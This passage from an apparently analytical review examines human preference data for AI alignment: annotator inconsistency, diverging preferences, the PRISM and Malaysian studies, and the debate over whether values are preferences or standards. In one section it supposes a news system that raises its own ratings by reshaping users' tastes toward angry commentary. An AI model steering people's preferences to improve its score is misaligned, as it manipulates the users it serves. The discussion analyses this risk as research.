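Many people changed their rating between the two app requests, but the shifts in each direction were about equal, so pooling the ratings would cancel most of the effect. Only the reactor requests had clearly different averages. Even there, someone who knows little about reactors might read the request for more power as a question about efficiency, in which case the wording changed what they thought they were judging.

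For the other four pairs, one researcher decided which prompt was more harmful, and about 8% of the paired ratings contradicted that judgment by more than 15 points. The headline figure for PluriHarms is 36% because it counts any gap of at least 15 points in all seven pairs, including gaps in the direction the researcher expected. For example, people rated a request for students' personal details 23 points higher on average than a question about how their school records grades, which is consistent with the researcher's own criteria. A follow-up survey also found some sensitivity to wording, but it tested only two pairs of prompts on 15 people.

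### Whether inconsistent annotators change the verdict

According to the study's most striking claim, removing inconsistent annotators raises average harm ratings by 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the detailed results support smaller numbers.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme they calculated:

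inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of their ratings

The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

To test the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding these counts, which gives 28, or 18.7% of 150. But the second count comes from removing the more consistent annotators, so the figure that matches the claim is 11.3%. PluriHarms also contains,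 by design, an unusually large number of borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily.

A more basic problem is that the measure compares ratings of different prompts, which Li and colleagues deliberately wrote to range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how invasive they are, while another rates them all between 85 and 95 because anything about privacy worries them. If their ratings of other topics vary equally, the first annotator gets the higher inconsistency score despite making finer distinctions. The 13-point gap may therefore reflect strictness among people who judge by topic rather than leniency among people with unstable preferences.

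It would also matter less for comparisons, which do not depend on how leniently someone uses a scale. Leniency does affect yes-or-no judgments of whether a prompt is harmful, the kind safety filters use.

### Whether a better noise model would be enough

The strongest reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that machine learning already has tools for unreliable labels. A developer can extend the Bradley-Terry model with an estimate of each annotator's reliability, or allow more error on difficult pairs. Pan and colleagues offer a method that leaves out labels that clash with those on similar texts. When they raised the share of deliberately flipped labels from 5% to 20%, their reward model's average squared error on HelpSteer rose only from 0.056 to 0.063. However, if annotators favour long answers across a whole class of texts, the biased labels will agree with one another, so this method can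 miss them.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer models could describe much of the inconsistency. They object that a single noise term does not distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording, even though developers should drop the first person's label and ask the second person a better question. They accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. But the percentage alone does not show whether the person was weighing real considerations or reacting to the layout.

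Labels from annotators who have no opinion are most harmful when an irrelevant feature of the answers determines their choice. Suppose 40% of annotators have no opinion between answers A and B, and the rest split 80–20 for A. If the 40% pick at random, A gets 68% of the votes and keeps its lead. If everyone lacks an opinion and picks at random, as might happen with two ordinary greetings, the reward model learns to score the answers about equally, which is sensible. But if the 40% all pick B because it is longer, A gets only 48% and loses.

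Ghafouri and colleagues also answer the objection that the odd scores come from people not paying attention. They report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. This answer is reasonable for the reactor prompts but weaker for the greeting, where carelessness would produce the same scores as having no opinion. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

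Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement, but an annotator can disagree with researchers and still label consistently.

Asking the same people to judge some comparisons twice would provide better evidence. It could show, for example, whether the minority choices in that project, an estimated 18%, were slips or sincere preferences. If people slip independently each time, they should repeat their earlier choices about 71% of the time. If they sincerely disagree with the majority, they should repeat their choices almost always. Widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to rely on ratings. They suggest repeating 5–8% of items, at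 least 20 items apart. They estimate that adding 500 repeats to a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each would cost $250.

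## The case that annotator disagreement reflects real differences

Two annotators can both judge carefully, make the same choices a month later, and still disagree with each other. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply covers style, personal preference and other factors in 356 words, and another says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone who enjoys detail and someone who wants a quick answer will choose differently, and neither has made a mistake. If three of four annotators pick the short reply and the developer keeps only the majority label, the record is the same as if all four had picked it.

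*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper on variation in human labels, treats that variation as an expression of diverse human values and urges developers to keep each annotator's label. It also acknowledges that separating genuine variation from error is still hard in practice.

### What annotators disagree about

The necklace replies come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two large datasets. Public preference data had usually hidden disagreement because only one annotator judged each pair or the developers merged the labels before release. With help from the datasets' creators, the researchers obtained and published the individual judgments.

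MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four annotators judged whether one reply in each pair was slightly better, significantly better, or tied with the other. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers counted the higher-scoring reply as preferred. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

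Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed ten causes of the disagreement. One pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

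| What the annotators seem to have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| What an unclear prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the reply should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
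| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the replies instead of asking the annotators. If one annotator picks the longer reply as a shortcut while another reads both and prefers the shorter, their disagreement also looks like a difference in taste about length. The samples were small, with 100 pairs per dataset used to build the list of causes and another 50 to test it. Three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs and reached only moderate agreement, about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

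The share of divided pairs is weak evidence by itself, because occasional slips could produce it. Suppose all four annotators prefer the same reply in every pair, but each independently picks the wrong one 12% of the time. They will all agree on 0.88⁴, or 60%, of the pairs, and the other 40% will look divided. The comparison with MultiPref's 39% is rough, since its annotators could also declare a tie. A 12% slip rate is not unusual. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For a choice between two options, that implies a slip rate of about 15%, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.25.

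Disagreements are harder to explain as mistakes when annotators strongly prefer opposite replies. In 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs in Zhang and colleagues' test data, one annotator considered the first reply significantly better and another considered the second significantly better.

Even if all the disagreement is sincere, most of it seems to concern taste. Length, format and unclear prompts make up about half of the causes recorded for MultiPref and 60% of those for HelpSteer2. Safety was a factor in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In many of the disputes over refusals, both replies refused and the annotators disagreed about how to say no. A user who dislikes long answers can ask for short ones, and a model can ask what an unclear prompt means. Neither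 remedy helps much with another MultiPref prompt, which asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one reply says there are none and the other lists some.

### How reward models treat a divided pair

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's label. They measured each model's confidence that one reply was better than the other. If a model captured disagreement, its confidence would be close to 50% on pairs that divided annotators.

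| Annotators' judgments | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were somewhat less confident about ties, but on MultiPref they favoured one reply as firmly when annotators were split as when they agreed. Training on all the labels made the models less confident about nearly everything, not just the divided pairs. When the researchers treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement, it did slightly worse than guessing at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. (Models that predict a range of scores did better.)

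A language model acting as judge on MultiPref had the same problem. It named a winner for 74% of the pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of those on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 50 prompts that one of their models rated most divisive in WildBench, an AI-judged test. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost in five. A judge like this will mark a model down for asking or refusing in such cases, even though its developer may have good reasons for that policy.

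### Who disagrees about contested topics

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to capture disagreements that everyday prompts rarely produce. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the person, and two were about something people in their community would dispute. The researchers told the models to keep replies under about 50 words, which removed most of the length differences that mattered so much in MultiPref.

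Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, with ratings that averaged 54 and were spread across the scale.

People's backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the links tested between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

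People's ratings are harder to compare when they discuss different topics, because a model may be better at some topics than others. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for people who had asked the same thing. All 14 people in one group, half of them religious, had asked whether God exists, and in groups like this people still rated the replies differently. The regional results are less certain. Mistral-7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But the rankings also varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be noise.

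No model won a majority. The most popular one in the US sample came first 45% of the time when a participant saw it alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude from this that no single model will satisfy everyone. That is probably true, but the figure would be below 100% even if everyone had identical tastes, because a model that usually gives the best answer sometimes doesn't.

Their simulation of who gets to choose is more informative. They drew groups of US participants at random and let each group pick one model for everybody. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white participants tended to pick models that suited the whole population slightly better but suited non-white participants worse. The average for the whole population would not show that loss.

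### Agreement on a word

Before the conversations, the PRISM participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more meant different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or reputable sources, and a smaller group mentioned peer review or fact-checking. A few wanted the truth even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect. These people would probably all accept the same answer about the capital of France, but on a contested question, someone who wants expert consensus and someone who distrusts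 it could choose opposite replies and both call their choice truthful. The study does not count how many people held each view, so it shows that the definitions differ but not how often.

Other requests conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% did not and the rest were mixed. Some asked for emotional support, while one called it "very creepy". Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Some people also attached conditions that a single comparison cannot record, such as that a model should "never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

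People wrote only about 40 words on average, so the answers show what came to mind first. Someone who left out politeness may have taken it for granted. Sorting the answers also involved judgment, and two people who sorted the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### The Malaysian study

People may find several answers acceptable, but all this evidence depends on the assumption that they prefer one. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, 1957 is a good answer, because Malaya gained independence that year. So is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that preference training picks one valid answer and loses the rest.

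Chua and colleagues wrote prompts based on Malaysian online discussions about matters such as religion, language and privacy, and had three language models answer each one. Twenty Malaysians judged the answers to 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. For 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers were acceptable to at least two of the three people. The researchers call the extra answers a "hidden consensus" and suggest that they reflect different cultural, historical and practical perspectives.

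But the participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. At that rate, a high figure is almost inevitable. Suppose each person accepts each answer with probability 0.65, regardless of what it says. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given answer is:

3(0.65)²(0.35) + (0.65)³ ≈ 0.718

The chance that at least two of the three answers pass that test is:

3(0.718)²(0.282) + (0.718)³ ≈ 0.81

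Random acceptance would therefore produce the same pattern in about 81% of prompts, slightly more than the study found. It would also produce results close to the study's on some of its other measures.

| Pattern | Measured | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more answers accepted by a majority | 85 of 107 | 86 |
| Prompts with two or more answers accepted by all three people | 23 of 107 | 20 |
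| Times a person accepted more than one answer | 225 of 321 | 231 |
| Times a person rejected all three answers | 6 of 321 | 14 |

To see whether people were accepting answers indiscriminately, Chua and colleagues checked whether those who accepted more answers chose unpopular ones more often. They found no link, but random acceptance would produce no link either. An answer that one person has accepted needs only one more vote from the other two people for a majority. If each of them accepts answers at random 65% of the time, it will get that vote 88% of the time, however many answers the first person accepts.

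This does not mean that people clicked at random, since they gave reasons for their choices, some of them specific. After reading a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, people accepted both a practical answer about office life and one about national identity. But the 79% shows only that the participants were tolerant, not that they held distinct cultural views, and when the same person accepts several answers, that suggests the divisions are not very sharp. The answers may also have been too similar to divide people. The researchers had asked one model to agree with the prompt, one to disagree and one to stay neutral, but on sensitive topics the answers often ended up close to the same cautious position. To link acceptance to culture, the researchers would need many more people from each background, because four of the seven ethnic groups in the study had only one participant.

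The study provides stronger evidence against forced choice. For 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances. A comparison without a tie option would still have produced a winner each time, without recording that people found the other answer acceptable too.

### Telling real differences from errors

People who think most disagreement is noise can accept that some of it is sincere. But they can reply that much of the rest comes from slips, vague prompts, or annotators with no opinion to record, and that keeping every label would preserve this noise too. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens group the possible sources of disagreement into the text, which may be ambiguous or lack context, the task, which may have vague instructions, and the annotators, who may differ in their values or how much care they take. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could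 learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not.

A few kinds of extra data would help to tell the main explanations apart:

| Explanation | The same person judges the pair again | Each person's choices across many pairs | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Often changes their choice | No steady pattern | The person may reject their own reason later |
| Unclear prompt | May repeat or change their reading | Split shrinks when the prompt is clearer | Describe different tasks |
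| Difference in taste or values | Usually repeats their choice | The same people tend to side together | Describe the same task but weigh things differently |

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reason probably made a mistake the first time, while a minority label with a reason that others accept is probably a legitimate reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the results to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from difficult sentences and how much from stable differences between annotators. The review step would need some adjustment for preferences, since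 people can accept that someone else likes short answers without sharing that preference.

If a dataset records who gave each label, researchers can see whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority. *NUTMEG* (Ivey et al., 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and where groups consistently give different labels. It can discount a careless annotator without treating a group's shared view as a mistake. However, a group can also share a misreading or a shortcut, and demographic groups are often a poor guide to individual choices. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that much of the variation in labels may come from how individuals react to particular items, more than from annotators' characteristics alone. Xu and Jurgens found that background matters in judgments of hate speech and toxicity but does not consistently explain disagreement on less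 social tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. An anonymous ID that links each person's judgments may therefore be more useful than their age or nationality.

Developers can collect this kind of data on a large scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of all comparisons. One preferred a reply about parenting because it recognised that "each child develops at their own pace", which is much more informative than the choice alone. The researchers also generated deliberately varied candidate replies, because a model's usual answers are so alike that people with different preferences have little to choose between.

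Evidence that a difference is stable does not settle whether a model should learn from it. In one PRISM conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, someone asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda. That person might well make the same choice again and give a clear reason.

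## The case that values are standards and not preferences

Some critics think that preferences are the wrong thing for developers to collect, however stable and well recorded they are. They hold that values are standards, such as honesty and fairness, that people use to judge choices, including their own. A preference can fall short of a standard, as when someone prefers a flattering answer but wishes they didn't.

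### From instructions to values

In a 2020 article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, their interests, and values. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling asks a chatbot for tonight's best bet. Five of these lead to different replies:

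| What the chatbot follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Names a bet |
| Revealed preferences | Names an exciting long shot, because he usually picks replies like that |
| Informed preferences | Does what he would want if he had the odds and his past losses in front of him |
| Interests | Steers him away from betting, even if he would object |
| Values | Also weighs his right to decide for himself and what he owes the family who depend on his wages |

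Preference comparisons are closest to revealed preferences, but Gabriel favoured aligning AI with values. He wanted a system that "does what it morally ought to do" by the standards of an individual or a society. He looked for principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements.

### Preferentism and the objections to it

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes this argument further. It defines preferentism as the view that preferences can represent human values and that AI should satisfy those preferences. It splits this view into four theses, objects to each and suggests an alternative. One thesis concerns expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

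| Thesis | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a score can represent | People make systematic errors, cannot rank some options, and form preferences out of reasons and values | Model how people evaluate options, weigh the results and then decide |
| A rational agent maximises expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality does not require a complete ranking, and the theory gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable | Build systems with consistent aims within a task but no ranking across tasks |
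| An AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, conflict and can be harmful | Follow the standards of a good assistant, or of whatever role the system has |
| An AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Combined answers may not track people's welfare or what is right | Follow standards that the people affected negotiate |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using a single score for an assistant that helps with everything, but not for narrower tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. In those tasks, people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result.

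### How often researchers equate values with preferences

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences were used as a stand-in for values in 82%, while 9% worked from principles, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant.

Smart and colleagues sampled highly cited papers from 2016–24 that cited at least one of four well-known works. Three of the four are the papers on learning from comparisons by Christiano, Bai, Ouyang and their respective colleagues, so the sample was likely to contain a high share of preference-based work. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the finding describes this sample and that some other researchers set out moral criteria.

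Some of the percentages are also more reliable than others. Pairs of readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thin", meaning that it left out social context, so the finding that 66% were thin is weak. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the rates they list for individual questions average 70%.

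A researcher can improve a training method without defining values. But nobody can check a paper's claim to have aligned a model with human values unless the paper defines those values.

### What a click leaves out

Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "fair" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. If I call a remark cruel, I am saying that it hurts someone and that this counts against it. "Preferred" is a thin concept because it conveys only that one option was ranked above another.

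Suppose an annotator rejects a joke about a bereaved child because it is cruel. Anyone who knows the reason can predict that the annotator would also reject a polite letter meant to humiliate someone. A model that learns only from the rejection, and not the reason for it, might avoid jokes, or avoid mentioning death, and still write the letter.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from HelpSteer2. A user had written "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply said it did not speak that language and asked for English. The other named the two unfamiliar words and asked for more context. The annotator slightly preferred the second, explaining that the first seemed a little snarky and that asking for English seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, an outsider might guess that the second reply's extra detail was the reason for the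 preference.

A defender of comparisons can answer that more data will correct the wrong guess, which is true when friendliness and length vary separately in the data. If annotators also reject long replies that are dismissive, for example, the reward model will learn that they weren't choosing replies for their length. But if friendly replies are nearly always longer, the comparisons cannot show which feature mattered.

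Even a long and consistent record of choices can mislead. Hegemann and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that handles a teacher's email. The teacher has always refused requests for thesis extensions, so the assistant refuses one from a student with a family emergency. The teacher would have granted it, because care for the student outweighs consistency in a case this serious. The record didn't include this exception because no similar case had come up.

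### Preferences that change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people have several layers of preference at once, from immediate wants to goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. All of these can shift. After a difficult choice, people often come to like the option they chose more than they did before. They plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it is within reach.

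Preferences also adapt to circumstances, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued. A worker who has never had a paid holiday may say she doesn't want one. An AI that acts on her answer will help preserve the conditions that shaped it.

Another problem arises when a system can change the preferences it learns. Suppose someone using a news app rates careful reporting 6 out of 10 and angry commentary 4. After 30 days of angry commentary, the ratings become 3 and 9. A system that always shows careful reporting gets 6 points a day. A system that shows angry commentary gets 4 points a day for 30 days and 9 a day from then on, so its total is higher after day 50. If the developer tells the system to maximise the user's ratings over a year, it does better by changing the user's preferences.

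The developer could count only the original ratings, which removes the incentive to change people's preferences. But the system would not be rewarded for helping someone acquire a taste they will be glad to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who practises an art form to appreciate it better. To distinguish this from manipulation, the developer needs a view about which changes are legitimate, and the ratings do not provide one.

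Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this problem, because the reward model scores one reply at a time using judgments that annotators have already made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption for short interactions. The danger grows when a system learns from the same users over months, or when it is scored on its total across many requests. A system scored on its total could gain by steering people towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

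### Options that people cannot rank

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think that neither option is better but also deny that the two are equal. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would be enough to make the person prefer moving. If it isn't enough, the person finds the options incomparable.

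The same pattern in a preference dataset defeats the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators split 50–50 between answers A and B. When they see A+, a version of A with one clear improvement, 90% prefer it to A, but they still split 50–50 between A+ and B. Then:

- An even split between A and B requires r(A) = r(B).
- An even split between A+ and B requires r(A+) = r(B).
- So r(A+) = r(A), which predicts an even split between A+ and A instead of 90–10.

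No scores fit all three results. If the data contains equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit puts A+ about 0.58 above B, and B about 0.58 above A. The reward model then predicts that 76% of people will prefer A+ to A and 64% will prefer A+ to B. Further training enlarges the error between A+ and B. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give A+ or B, the ideal trained model gives A+ about 300 times as often as B, although people are evenly divided between the two.

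These splits do not prove that anyone finds A and B incomparable. Half the annotators may love B and the other half dislike it, so that no small improvement to A changes anyone's mind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that someone who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days, and will look irrational to a system that assumes a complete ranking. People with firm tastes, by contrast, would repeat their choices.

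A preferentist can reply that the problem is the Bradley-Terry model, not scores in general. The model assumes the same amount of randomness in every comparison, but similar options are easier to compare. Suppose the randomness follows a normal curve and is 20 times as large when people compare A or A+ with B as when they compare A+ with A. Scores that place B halfway between A and A+ then predict that 90% will prefer A+ to A and about 51% will prefer A+ to B, close to the observed splits.

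This corrects the predictions, but A+ still scores higher than B, so a system that maximises the scores will push people towards A+. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people into particular careers, or societies into particular structures, before those people have formed a preference.

Some decision theorists regard incomplete rankings as irrational because other people could exploit anyone who has them. Someone who prefers A+ to A but cannot rank either against B might trade A+ for B and then B for A, and end up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen that offers a rule to prevent this, which is never to accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule and has given up A+ for B will refuse to trade B for A.

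### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit each system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should recognise when it doesn't know what someone wants, and help a person think through a choice like the one about emigrating without pretending to know the answer. It should give a person's considered values priority over a passing request, and refuse to harm others. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards. The assistant would still learn each user's preferences, because it needs them to help.

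Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already train models on standards but call those standards preferences. Annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves, so their choices are evidence of how those standards apply.

If that is right, part of the dispute is about how to describe RLHF, but the description has practical consequences. If values are standards, an annotator's choice can be wrong. An annotator who picks a false answer has misapplied the standard of truthfulness, and the developer has no reason to train the model to match that choice.

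If values are standards, the majority also doesn't automatically decide. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. A developer who adds up their preferences has a case for building it, while one who follows a standard of respect for authors might give copyright holders a veto. Like Ouyang and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give more weight to the people a text affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that these people often know more about the harm it does.

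### The preferentist replies

A preferentist can accept much of this and still base values on preferences. The gambler's clicks may be a poor guide, but what he would want after looking at the odds and thinking it over may be a good one. These idealised preferences correct well for ignorance and haste. They help less when someone changes without learning anything new, for example by adopting a different way of life. Neither the earlier nor the later self is better informed, so the developer needs some other reason to favour one.

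Another reply is to treat preferences as evidence of what people value. On this point the two sides nearly agree, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that preferences can serve as proxies for values. They still differ when preferences conflict with a standard such as honesty. If 60% of annotators prefer a reassuring falsehood, a developer who aims to satisfy preferences has a reason to train towards it, while one who uses preferences as evidence about honesty has a reason to discard those labels.

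Preferentists can also ask where the standards come from. If people choose them by voting or bargaining, preferences have simply returned at a higher level. There is even a formal argument for combining preferences all the way down. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group of people who all obey the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs about the world. Applied to AI, his theorem concerns a system that obeys the same axioms and prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

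U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of its assumptions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that people, or a well-designed AI, must be able to rank all options. They also note that comparing one person's gain with another's requires a moral judgment that utility theory does not provide. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who did not know which member of the group they would be should give each possibility the same probability.

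Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that standards come from agreement, which differs from counting votes. A fair agreement rests on reasons that each party can accept, and people who will never agree on how to rank all outcomes may still agree on some minimum rules. Where real negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept standards that people would hypothetically agree to. In practice, though, the developer usually has to work out what those standards are.

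### How much a list of principles leaves open

Developers have begun to write their standards down, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much discretion such principles leave to the person or model that applies them. They borrow the idea of discretion from law, where judges must weigh conflicting principles.

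In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator who cares most about accuracy may prefer a reply that mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another who cares most about reducing anxiety may prefer one that recommends rest. Both annotators can accept the same principles and differ only in how they rank them.

The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input. For each pair of replies in two safety datasets, they had GPT-4o decide which reply better followed each principle, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a reply, or at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other. The researchers call the second case a consensus.

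They then counted how often people and models went against a consensus. They also used the conflicts to work out which principles each group put first, and how many pairs of principles each model ranked in the opposite order from the annotators.

| Who chose between the replies | Against consensus, Anthropic harmlessness data | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Pairs of principles in opposite order, Anthropic | Pairs of principles in opposite order, PKU |
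|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 29% | 14% | – | – |
| Two reward models trained on their choices | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 7% | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 35% | 25% |

Buyl and colleagues describe going against a consensus as "arbitrary", which is too strong. Anthropic's annotators had not seen these principles and had largely decided for themselves what "harmful" meant. A consensus can be a single principle favouring one reply while the other 20 favour neither, so an annotator who goes against it may care about something else. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's reading of the principles, which explains why GPT-4o almost never disagreed with it. Annotators also make mistakes. At the error rate estimated for the summarisation project, they would go against even a perfect consensus about 18% of the time,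 which is more than the PKU figure and over half of Anthropic's.

When principles conflicted in Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, but they didn't favor or reject any principle every time. A developer who publishes a list of principles without ranking them therefore leaves annotators to resolve these conflicts.

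Buyl and colleagues also suggest that RLHF may fail to pass on how people weigh principles. Two small language models ordered 39% and 69% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators before training on the Anthropic data, and 44% and 71% differently afterward. But the researchers tested the models by asking which of two replies was better, whereas RLHF mainly changes what a model writes.

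A standard can also change when a developer applies it through comparisons. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that Anthropic aimed for harmlessness in Constitutional AI but had a model pick the less harmful of two replies. If both are harmful, the model still picks one. The instructions also told the model to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say, but an ethical reply is not always polite.

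### Principles from people's reasons

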